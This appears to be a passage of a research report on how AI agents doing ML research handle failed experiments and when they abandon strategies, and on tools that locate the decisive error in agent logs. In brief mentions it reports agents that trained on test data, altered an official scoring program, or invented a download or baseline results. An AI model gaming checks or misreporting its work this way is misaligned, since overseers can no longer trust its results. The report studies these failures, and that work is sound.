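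A separate study supports part of the finding. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran six agents on another version of the speedrun, where the aim is to reduce training time (METR, 2026). Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR told the agents to explore ideas with few runs and confirm promising ones with eight. Agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions more than 40 times. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 one of about 1 per cent.

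An agent that tests many variants will easily mistake luck for progress. Among 100 useless variants with one run each, the best will typically look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. Rerunning the winner on new seeds shows whether its lead was luck, and some systems now do this automatically. The one in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures the noise before crediting any improvement, then repeats its best results on new seeds. But these checks apply only to apparent successes, so a good idea that scored badly by chance gets no second run unless the agent chooses to rerun it.

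Two prolific contributors to the speedrun told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One spent about 25 hours on a single record, around 20 of them on exploration that mostly failed. Those hours are relevant to the time version of the bottleneck claim, but they include thinking of ideas and trying them as well as finding out why the ideas failed. One of the two said that the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power.

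### Why a null result holds only for the recipe tested

Duhem's argument applies even to a large, bug-free experiment, because the experiment tests the rest of the training recipe along with the new idea. A new way of normalising updates changes their size, so a learning rate that suited the old recipe may now be too high. If the loss gets worse, the normalisation has failed only at that learning rate and may work well at another. The same caution applies when an agent has tried an idea only on a small dataset.

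The best agents in the August study retested earlier results as their recipes changed, and one late retest saved 31 steps. After adding an improvement, they removed the other components one at a time and dropped any that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new normalisation had made them useless. Agents also returned to old failures. After changing the rest of its recipe, Opus 5 retuned β₂, which controls how quickly the optimiser discounts the size of past gradients, and set a new record. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it looked for pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

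Earlier models were worse at this. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990. This result is not comparable with the August figures, because the agents could read other people's submissions and staff intervened about 100 times.

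The agents did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate when they tried a new optimiser, so they dropped some promising methods too early. They dropped SOAP in the first round, for example, but Opus 4.7's best recipe in the last round used it for some of the model's layers. SOAP's early failure, like Kimi K3's later failure with it, was therefore poor evidence against using it in other combinations.

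GPT-5.5 also stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, although the loss often improves most during that phase. Both agents kept adding components, but only about 5 per cent of runs tested removing any, even though one thorough round of removing and retuning saved about 20 steps.

An idea may also fail because of how one particular program implements it. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents using DeepSeek models write many independent programs for the same written idea, on 31 small classification tasks. The programs' accuracy typically varied by about one percentage point. But between 69 and 83 per cent of programs scored identically on all three seeds, so rerunning one program with new seeds would usually have shown no noise.

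The best-scoring programs that Ning and colleagues selected beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 or 0.80 points, depending on the set-up. New programs for the same ideas gained only 0.10 and 0.35 points. A few tasks account for much of the difference, so its size is uncertain. A failure may also come from the program rather than the idea, so if an idea matters, asking another agent to implement it from scratch can reveal more than running another seed. Grok failed twice with row normalisation, which suggests checking that the second attempt has not repeated the first one's mistake.

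Twenty rejected ideas form 190 pairs, and testing each pair on eight seeds would take 1,520 runs. Nobody can retest everything, so an agent has to choose which failures to revisit. It can only choose well if it knows how and why each one failed.

### Records that allow an idea to be reopened

The speedrun's public history is little help in diagnosing failures because, as METR pointed out in an April 2026 note, it contains only successes. METR counted 77 records since May 2024, four of them credited partly to AI agents. One of the four agents had found that compiled code was silently ignoring a setting called window_size, a bug that people had missed for months. Anyone who changed the setting during that time would have seen no effect, and could have recorded a null result for an idea they hadn't actually tested.

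A single line such as the "discard" in Karpathy's autoresearch table would not help a later researcher notice this. A useful record for the deception experiment might look like the following invented example.

| What to record | Example | How it helps later |
|---|---|---|
| Code, and the recipe it changed | Saved script, based on recipe 14 | Shows what has changed since |
| Prediction | Deception falls by at least four points | Defines what counted as failure |
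| Every score, with its seed | 41, 44 and 39 per cent on seeds 1 to 3 | Lets others estimate the noise |
| Checks on the program | Correct weights loaded; known method reproduced | Makes a bug less likely |
| Settings tried | One learning rate | Identifies gaps in the search |
| Smallest effect the test could detect | About 12 points | Reveals a weak test |
| When to try again | After any change to the grader or learning rate | Tells an agent which failures to revisit |

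In this case the test had little chance of detecting the four-point gain the researcher predicted. Without the sixth row, a later reader might take the failure as good evidence that the idea does not work.

Some systems already keep parts of such a record. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a system in which agents research robot navigation and every experiment has a card with its prediction and outcome. The agents cannot alter a card afterwards, which makes it harder to reinterpret a failure as something they had expected. Each experiment also changes one thing in a named earlier configuration. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* is an archive of 10,428 runs from the May study, with training logs and scores for each and the training script for most.

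Even a complete archive needs consistent labels. Prime Intellect asked Claude to analyse the May runs, and Claude reported that during one phase the Codex agent had never repeated an experiment on several seeds. Codex had done so, but Claude missed the repeats because it searched for "_s2" and Codex's file names ended in "_seed2".

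## Giving up an approach that is not working

An agent that knows why an experiment failed still has to decide whether to repair or tune the current approach (an execution-level change) or replace it (a strategy-level change). Agents can err by tuning a method that has stopped improving or by dropping a promising idea after one small test. Two groups of researchers documented such mistakes in 2026. In both studies, an AI reviewer had told the agent what was wrong, but the agent made minor changes and carried on.

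### Two parts of the performance gap

*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that post-train language models. Post-training teaches a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to do something more useful, such as solving mathematics problems. The agent receives a base model, a benchmark and a time limit, and tries to submit a trained model that scores highly on the benchmark.

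A strategy, in their definition, combines three choices:

- the training algorithm, such as supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers and training reinforces the good ones
- the source of the data, which may be an existing dataset, the model's own output or a mixture
- the stages of training, such as fine-tuning alone or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

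Everything else counts as execution, including the learning rate, the format of the data and bug fixes.

Let *V*\*(*s*) be the best score that strategy *s* could reach with ideal execution, and *V*\* the best score that any strategy could reach. If an agent starts with strategy *s₁*, never changes it and achieves a best score of *V*, its shortfall splits into two parts:

*V*\* − *V* = [*V*\* − *V*\*(*s₁*)] + [*V*\*(*s₁*) − *V*]

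The strategy-level gap is the difference between the best score any strategy could reach and the best score the agent's strategy could reach. The execution-level gap is the difference between the best score the agent's strategy could reach and the agent's actual score. Suppose the best strategy could reach 90 per cent, the agent's strategy could reach 70, and the agent scores 60. Better tuning can then gain at most 10 points, and the other 20 require a different strategy.

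In a real project nobody knows *V*\* or *V*\*(*s₁*), because finding them would mean trying every strategy with every setting. Lim and colleagues therefore counted how often agents changed strategy, then tried several ways of getting them to change.

### How rarely agents changed strategy

The counts come from 1,338 recorded attempts at PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives agents ten hours and one H100 processor. The attempts cover seven tests, four base models and 20 combinations of agent model and scaffold. In 900 of them, the agent started at least one training run. Lim and colleagues labelled the strategy of each run with scripts and a language model, checked the labels by hand, and compared each run with the next one. The strategy changed in 74 of the 3,557 pairs of consecutive runs.

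| Scaffold | Most common first algorithm | Changes of strategy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fine-tuning all the weights (71.9%) | 54 of 1,203 | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | Fine-tuning a small set of weights (89.5%) | 15 of 943 | 1.6% |
| OpenCode | Fine-tuning all the weights (66.4%) | 5 of 1,411 | 0.4% |
| All | | 74 of 3,557 | 2.1% |

The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. In all 28 combinations of test and base model, Claude Code was more likely than Codex to start by fine-tuning all the weights.

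Of the 74 changes, 38 were to the data source, 35 to the algorithm and one to the stages. The 35 algorithm changes occurred in 16 attempts, and 15 of those changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning. So fewer than 2 per cent of the agents that trained anything tried another algorithm.

The overall rate is probably a little too low, because Lim and colleagues could identify the data source for only 1,401 of the transitions. If agents changed their data equally often in the rest, the rate would be about 3.7 per cent. This is still small, since attempts that included training had about four transitions on average, and a single change of strategy in each would have produced a rate of about 25 per cent.

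The agents rarely changed strategy even when their results were poor. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Claude Code's average score was about 5 per cent, yet it changed strategy in only 10.6 per cent of transitions, and the other scaffolds changed even less. Claude Code never changed strategy on a test of calling software tools, but it had less reason to, because its models averaged 86 per cent. In a supplementary attempt on school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 completed 13 training runs, all using supervised fine-tuning. Its final model solved 46.7 per cent of 150 problems, while the untrained model solved 50.7 per cent.

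Changing strategy did not always help. One agent moved from fine-tuning to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and raised its model's win rate on a writing test from 8 to 16.7 per cent. Another agent made the same change with a different base model, and an external measure of quality fell from 0.539 to 0.478 even though the training's own measure improved.

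Whether to change strategy depends on why the score is low, because a near-zero score sometimes has a simple cause that a new strategy would not remove. An agent using GLM-5.2 trained two models, one of which solved one of the 30 AIME problems and the other two. It then discovered that a configuration file was cutting off every answer at 2,048 tokens. After it corrected the limit, each model solved seven. If the agent had responded to the low scores by switching to reinforcement learning, it could have spent hours on a new method without fixing the fault.

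### Supplying experience and more reasoning

Lim and colleagues next asked what agents would need in order to change strategy. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, for three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (writing short programs) and AIME 2025. Each attempt had ten hours on four processors, and they repeated each set-up three times.

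They first gave the agent three aids:

- a journal that kept its plans, results and lessons where it could reread them
- a library of skills distilled from 908 documents about training software, including advice on diagnosing silent failures
- an evaluator agent, another copy of Opus 4.6, which examined trained models on request and suggested what to do next

Without the aids, the agent closed 48.6 per cent of the gap between the base model and Qwen's official instruction-following version. With them, it closed 75.1 per cent. Removing the evaluator lowered the result most, to 56.8 per cent, so a separate agent for diagnosis seems to have been useful. The size of the improvement is also in tension with Lim and colleagues' earlier remark that the execution-level gap leaves limited room for improvement, since the agent improved largely by executing better.

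In one representative attempt per test, the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's execution-level suggestions, such as changes to output format and learning rates, but none of the 21 strategy-level suggestions.

On HumanEval, according to the journal, fine-tuning had levelled off at 102 or 103 problems out of 164. The evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews and at one point wrote "ABANDON FURTHER SFT" (supervised fine-tuning). The agent wrote a reinforcement learning program but never ran it, and trained 14 fine-tuned variants instead. On AIME, the agent was using only reinforcement learning and three times ignored advice to begin with some fine-tuning. It was apparently attached to whichever strategy it had started with.

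The 21 refusals are weaker evidence than they look, because Lim and colleagues counted a suggestion again each time the evaluator repeated it, and 11 of the 21 come from one disagreement in one attempt. Still, failing to understand the advice does not easily explain why the agent refused these suggestions and accepted 22 others. The agent and the evaluator were the same model, which recognised as the evaluator that fine-tuning had stopped working but did not act on this as the agent.

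More computation didn't lead to new strategies either. With the aids, the agent used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as without them. On GSM8K, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of its token use, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On HumanEval, the first half added 51.8 points and the second half added 9.8. On AIME, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could easily be chance.

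These figures show what agents achieved with their tokens, but they are not a clean test of reasoning because Lim and colleagues did not run the same agent at several levels of reasoning effort. An agent that thinks longer before each decision might behave differently from one that continues for longer.

### Telling the agent to switch

People then made the decision for the agent at two points. Before training began on AIME, a human reviewer read the agent's plan for supervised fine-tuning and asked it to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning. The agent went further and skipped fine-tuning altogether, because it found that the base model could already produce the required answer format. This showed that it could carry out a strategy it had not chosen, but it then stuck to the new strategy as it had to its own. Its best score came within the first few training runs and later runs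 mostly scored zero, yet the agent kept adjusting settings without going back to its best model.

In the other test, the researchers took one completed attempt for each benchmark, returned to a point partway through, and told the agent to switch to reinforcement learning, with an extra round of fine-tuning on HumanEval. In another version, they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without suggesting an alternative. The agent had the same amount of time left in every version.

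| What happened after the branch point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent continued by itself | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| A person asked it to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| A person told it to switch | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The instruction to switch gained 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 on HumanEval. The two extra AIME problems mean little, especially as the model had eight tries at each. When asked only to reconsider, the agent decided to keep fine-tuning all three times. (The 48.0 per cent comes from 150 problems instead of the full test, and the single AIME success from one try per problem.)

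Lim and colleagues conclude that agents don't decide to reconsider a strategy and try another. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they chose the branch points and the alternatives after seeing how the attempts had ended. No agent has that information in the middle of a project.

The attempts they chose had also gone badly. Other attempts with the same aids but no human instruction averaged 77.3 per cent on GSM8K and 62.8 per cent on HumanEval. The instruction brought one HumanEval attempt up to the average and left the GSM8K attempt 12 points below it. Switching seems to have rescued attempts that were stuck, but it may do much less for a typical one.

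The person also gave an instruction, which developers train agents to follow, while the evaluator made a suggestion that the agent was free to decline. This difference is separate from the quality of their advice. Lim and colleagues did not try delivering the evaluator's advice as an instruction, which would be a useful comparison. If the agent obeyed and its scores rose, a small change to the scaffold would solve much of the problem.

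### When a switch is worth trying

An agent doesn't have to be confident in an alternative before switching to it. It can save its best model so far, so a failed switch costs only the improvement it would have made in the same time by continuing. If the alternative works with probability *p* and then gains *G* points, and continuing would gain *c* points on average, switching is worthwhile when:

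*p* × *G* > *c*

At the HumanEval plateau, continued fine-tuning was changing the score by about one problem in 164, or 0.6 points. If reinforcement learning would gain ten points when it worked, the agent should have tried it even with a 7 per cent chance of success. Early in an attempt, switching needs a higher chance of success to be worthwhile, because fine-tuning still brings large gains and *c* is high.

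To apply the rule, the agent has to estimate *c*, and a flat score doesn't always mean that *c* is low. In the GLM-5.2 example, the scores were close to zero, and removing the token limit raised the number of problems solved by about five. An agent will switch too early if it mistakes a bug for a plateau, and too late if it expects the next adjustment to work after the last ten failed.

Lim and colleagues propose having agents explicitly choose whether to continue or switch after every evaluation, and training them on pairs of attempts that branch from the same point. The agent considered switching after each of the three requests to reconsider but kept its approach, which suggests that an explicit choice would not be enough by itself. Training on branched pairs looks more promising because it would show the agent how such decisions turned out. Nobody has yet reported results from it.

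Opus 4.6 is also no longer a leading model. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and found them less reliable in this setting. Some attempts trained on test data, and some Fable 5 attempts altered the official scoring program. One Fable 5 attempt spent about 72 per cent of its time working out why training was slow. The newer models may be better at returning to rejected options when they have more time, since Opus 5 and Fable 5 went back to ideas that had failed earlier in Prime Intellect's speedrun study. However, most of these ideas were parts of a training recipe, not whole strategies.

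### Two research questions without a score

Agents that post-train a model can see their score, but much research has no number to show that an approach has stalled. Kirgis and colleagues designed their study of two unpublished papers to test agents in this situation. They call the method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their answer. The agent cannot have memorised the answer, since the papers are unpublished, and the researchers who review its paper have spent months on the question.

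One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas" of language models, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether changes to a model's weights could be used to separate a persona into traits, measure them and control them. The other question, from a team at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models become less accurate when new data differ from the data they were given, and the user gets no warning. The agent had to design an alarm for this that worked without access to the right answers and used a property specific to this type of model.

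Each Claude Opus 4.8 agent had credit for renting processors in addition to the $3,000 for model usage. It could start subagents, track its spending and the time, and request reviews from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper. Staff intervened to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable final draft.

The reviewers scored the papers on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The personas paper received a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. Both reviewers criticised the choice of data and the writing. They were impressed by the literature reviews, though, and thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

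The agents needed no engineering help except with the scaffold fault. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing directory. When a repeat of its experiment on a second model seemed to contradict its main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but none of the agents did.

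### Hypotheses dropped after small tests

The agents were much less careful when an idea failed. Because agents in earlier trial runs had settled on an approach too soon, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had done enough. The personas agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it tested one, saw some basic positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

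The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline but never tried a seventh. It decided instead that no alarm of the required kind could exist and wrote a paper arguing this.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim from a few examples. But he also wrote that, in his own experience, the signals the agent had tested do not work. The agent was therefore probably right that these ideas had failed, but it generalised too far from them, since six unsuccessful signals are weak evidence about signals nobody has tried.

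In the personas project, the tests may have been too small to show real effects. The agent had planned to show that changing one trait would also change behaviour it had not trained, but it dropped this claim after an early null result. It also failed to produce reward hacking or emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to misbehave more widely. The reviewer, David Africa, thought the small, hand-written training sets were largely responsible, because these behaviours are hard to produce. This mistake is worrying in safety research because a reader might take the null result to mean that this kind of training is harmless.

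Both agents had started with their most ambitious hypothesis. Each time a small test went badly, they moved to a less ambitious one, so they ended up with the weakest idea on their list.

### Reviews that found the flaws

The AI reviewers caught most of these problems. Over 15 rounds of revision, the subagent that read the finished papers never recommended acceptance. It objected that failure with six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's criticism. It also called the personas agent's traits hand-picked, as Africa did.

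The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. By the end, the papers described their limitations thoroughly, and Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty. But caveats could not make up for a small test, and neither agent redesigned its main experiment, although both had the resources to do so. The personas agent had used just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40 per cent, and one of them declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline.

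Part of the trouble was that the reviews mixed fatal problems with trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case developers could use the reviews as a training signal. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish this. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as well. The subagent also rated the papers too highly, usually giving "weak reject" where the experts rejected outright.

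### Poor judgement, lack of creativity or lock-in

The study's coauthors disagree about why the agents did not recover. Some blame poor judgement or reasoning. Others think the agents lacked the creativity to design a better experiment after their first ideas failed. Still others describe "epistemic lock-in", where an agent cannot make good use of evidence against its approach. These explanations have different implications for the claim that diagnosis is the bottleneck.

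| Explanation | What the agent gets wrong | Is it a failure of diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement | It does not see that the test is too small or the conclusion too broad | Yes, it has misread what the failure shows |
| Lack of creativity | It understands the flaw but cannot think of a better experiment | No, it is short of ideas |
| Lock-in | It understands the flaw and has an alternative, but carries on | Only if diagnosis includes deciding whether to change approach |

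The TabPFN agent's early decisions to give up on its six approaches look like poor judgement, or failed diagnosis in the ordinary sense. The agent apparently treated weak evidence as strong, and no reviewer had yet told it that the evidence was weak.

The agent's behaviour after the reviews is harder to classify. By then it had an accurate account of what was wrong, so a lack of diagnosis no longer explains why it continued, unless it failed to see which criticisms mattered most. It may have had no better idea, or it may have been unwilling to abandon days of work. One way to find out would be to give the data and the reviews to a new agent that had not done the work. If the new agent designed a better experiment, the original agent's unwillingness to start over would be the likelier explanation, whereas more caveats would suggest a lack of creativity. The original agents could have used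 subagents to get this fresh look themselves, but they rarely did.

The HumanEval attempt in the post-training study is a clearer case of lock-in. Better failure attribution would not have helped that agent, because it already had a correct diagnosis in its journal, a specific alternative from the evaluator and a program ready to run.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25 per cent of the time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the same problems appeared in all five of their runs, which included two pilots and a rerun with another model. The problems are therefore probably common in such projects, but this does not establish a success rate. The study also has no human comparison. The original researchers spent months on their papers, and nobody knows how well a person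 would have done in six days.

The reviewers could have been harsher because they knew that an AI system had written the papers, or because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. However, their main criticisms matched those of the AI reviewer, which had no rival paper to defend, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection. Kapoor and Narayanan, who ran the study, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI systems improving themselves, so they recruited collaborators with other views and asked 12 of them for predictions in advance. The median estimate was a 30 per cent chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance, so the failures did not surprise most of them.

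The task may have encouraged one of the errors. The agents had to hand in a paper and had no option to report failure, so an agent with six failed approaches might well present them as a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues accept this, but point out that a person in that position could have returned to exploring while there was still time.

The scaffold is a more serious concern. A fault in OpenClaw crashed the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context with each repair. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay argued that skills such as budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring belong to the scaffold as much as to the model.

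The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex was a partial test of this. It repeated the TabPFN project at a setting called "ultra", which coordinates several agents. If the agent stopped with resources left, the scaffold had another model review the paper and sent the agent back to work. The new agent made one clear improvement by finding a dataset in which the change over time was real rather than artificial. But it again ran tests that were too small, made no new contribution and reported a negative finding.

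The rerun had the opposite budgeting problem from the first two runs. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper. The unspent budgets in the first two runs therefore probably depended on the model or the scaffold, whereas the reliance on small tests continued after both were changed. One rerun cannot rule out that a better scaffold would help, and Kirgis and colleagues spent less time adapting this one.

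They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original scaffold, using the logs of the pilot runs. Claude made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them addressed the main problems. Pilot runs with reasoning switched off had the same basic failures, but produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing.

### Newer models on Epoch AI's own work

Newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents used. The research group Epoch AI has tested more recent models on tasks from its own work, grading them by the standard it expects of its employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

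One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes was to misdiagnose a fault in its own set-up. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do, much as the TabPFN agent had treated its small tests as evidence that no alarm was possible. The models also did better at suggesting research directions than at turning them into experiments that someone could run.

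Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

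Relying on a first attempt differs slightly from refusing to abandon a failing strategy, because an agent that is satisfied with its first result may never notice that anything has failed. The preference for its own work could make this worse, since an agent that overrates its results will see little reason to start again. Epoch AI's scores combine these weaknesses with others, such as cluttered graphics, so we can't tell from them how much of the shortfall comes from poor decisions about when to change course. They are still some evidence that the failures in the shadow evaluations were not unique to Opus 4.8.

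## Finding what went wrong in research that an AI carried out

When an agent runs the experiments, people may have to diagnose the agent as well as the experiment. Suppose an agent tests the training method from the deception example and reports that it does not work. The scores in the report are real, but 700 steps earlier, while repairing a crash, the agent had pointed the scoring script at the untrained model. The only evidence of this is in the log, which records every message, command and output and can run to thousands of steps.

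In benchmarks for this second layer of diagnosis, a model must read the log of a failed run and identify the step after which the run could not recover, and often the cause too. Most use logs of tens of steps from agents that answer questions or do office work. Finding the decisive mistake in a week of research is probably harder.

### Defining the decisive mistake

Much of this work builds on Who&When, a dataset introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, in most of which several agents worked together to answer questions using websites and files. The paper defines a mistake at step *t* as decisive if the failed run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step. In this hypothetical run, the earlier steps stay the same and the later ones are corrected as needed. If several mistakes qualify,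 the earliest counts as the decisive error.

Three experts read the logs and judged what would have happened if these changes had been made, but nobody made them. The work took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. The best automatic method named the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. In one method, a model chose the half of the log it thought contained the mistake, then repeated the process within that half. This resembles bisection, except that the model guesses from reading the log instead of running a test. More recently, *ReCast* (2026) reports that a GPT model that checked each step in turn found the marked step in 32 per cent of runs by automatically generated systems and 19 per cent of runs by a hand-built one.

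The definition can pick out a mistake that the agent had already overcome, because it also corrects the later steps. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, found such a case in Who&When. The experts had blamed a failed attempt to use a web browser, but the system recovered by switching to another agent. The run could no longer recover only after the system later invented a file path. They therefore look for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. This suits research better, since agents often make mistakes and repair them. In 44 failed runs of one system, the annotators counted 295 failures, or nearly seven per run.

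### From execution record to verdict

AgentRx, which Microsoft first released in February 2026, reaches its verdict in five steps:

1. It converts the log into a standard format, so that it can handle records from different agents.
2. A language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tools' specifications and any written policy, and others from the task and the steps so far.
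3. AgentRx checks each step against the constraints that apply to it. A program checks simple facts such as whether two numbers match, and a language model checks the rest.
4. Every violation goes into a validation log, along with the step and the evidence.
5. Another call to a language model, the judge, reads the task, the run, the violations and a checklist of questions about types of failure. It names the critical step and a category, and may disregard violations that it considers irrelevant.

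In one run, a shopping assistant told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that recounted the options in the tool's response, and the count did not match. In the deception experiment, a useful constraint would require the grader to load the weights that training has just saved. The violation would appear when the agent scored the model, and the judge would still have to trace it back to the faulty repair.

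To test the system, Barke and colleagues spent 62.5 hours annotating 170 failed runs. Three people independently labelled 30 runs, and their agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The table lists the nine categories and their approximate shares of all critical failures, with invented examples from alignment research.

| Category | Share | How it might look in an alignment experiment |
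|---|---|---|
| Misreading a tool's output | 31% | The agent takes an error rate for an accuracy |
| Departing from instructions or the plan | 24% | It trains with one seed when the plan says three |
| Underspecified request | 12% | Nobody has told it which model to train |
| Inventing information | 10% | It reports a baseline that it never ran |
| Wrong plan for the goal | 8% | It sets out to reduce refusals instead of deception |
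| Blocked by safety or access rules | 6% | A filter rejects the harmful prompts that the test needs |
| System failure | 5% | The server that hosts the grader goes down |
| Unsupported request | 4% | It has no tool for inspecting a model's weights |
| Invalid tool call | 1% | It starts the grader without naming a model |

GPT-5 was the judge in the main tests. For each group of runs, the next table shows how well GPT-5 did when it read only the log and how well the best AgentRx set-up did.

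| Runs | Median steps | Right step, log alone | Right step, AgentRx | Right category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 59.3% |

The high scores come from runs with about three steps to choose from. On the web and file tasks, which are the most like research, AgentRx found the right step in little more than a third of runs. A user would also do slightly worse than the table suggests, because the best set-up differed between groups and a user wouldn't know in advance which one to pick. For the cloud incidents, the best set-up used only the checklist, without the constraints.

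The evidence sometimes misled the judge. In one run, a system made up a successful PDF download and planned around it. Much later, a safety filter blocked the run, and AgentRx identified the filter as the cause of the failure instead of the made-up download. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) similarly notes that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it.

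### Why a rerun is stronger evidence than a reading

Finding a mistake in a failed run does not show that the mistake caused the failure. *VERSE* (2026) planted faults in agents' runs, and only 35.7 per cent of them turned the run into a failure. A reader who finds a harmless fault in a failed run could easily blame it for a failure that something else caused. Reading the runs also identified the kind of fault much more reliably than its location.

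Benchmark scores can exaggerate how well models read logs. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) showed that always blaming the last step is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on the collections they tested. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a benchmark of more than 12,000 failures, each made by injecting one error into a run. For one type of agent, a simple classifier found every injected error, even though it saw each step's reasoning separately and so could not compare a claim with earlier evidence. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56 and 59 per cent of them. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error.

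A controlled rerun tests the cause directly. The tester restores everything to its state just before the suspected step, changes that step and lets the same agent continue. Because agents behave partly at random, the tester does this several times, and also repeats the original action several times from the same point. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a diagnosis by the difference:

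causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The subtraction matters because a failed run often succeeds on a second try. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded.

Researchers gave 13 recent models 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, averaging 66 steps each, and let each model replace one action per run. In one run, the agent had not sent a customer the right e-mail. GPT-6 Astra rewrote the e-mail at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original e-mail. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, although three of five did with the original refund. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, at 51.3 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable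 5.1, running below its full reasoning effort, scored 36.1, but the test was too small to separate any two models reliably.

Repairing a run by changing one action doesn't necessarily reveal what originally went wrong. Many successful repairs made the agent read a document it had skipped, which could help even if its main mistake was something else. Some failures also have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found an action that made success impossible in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. The TabPFN agent failed in a similar way when it stopped looking after six failed approaches, since it could have resumed at any time before its resources ran out.

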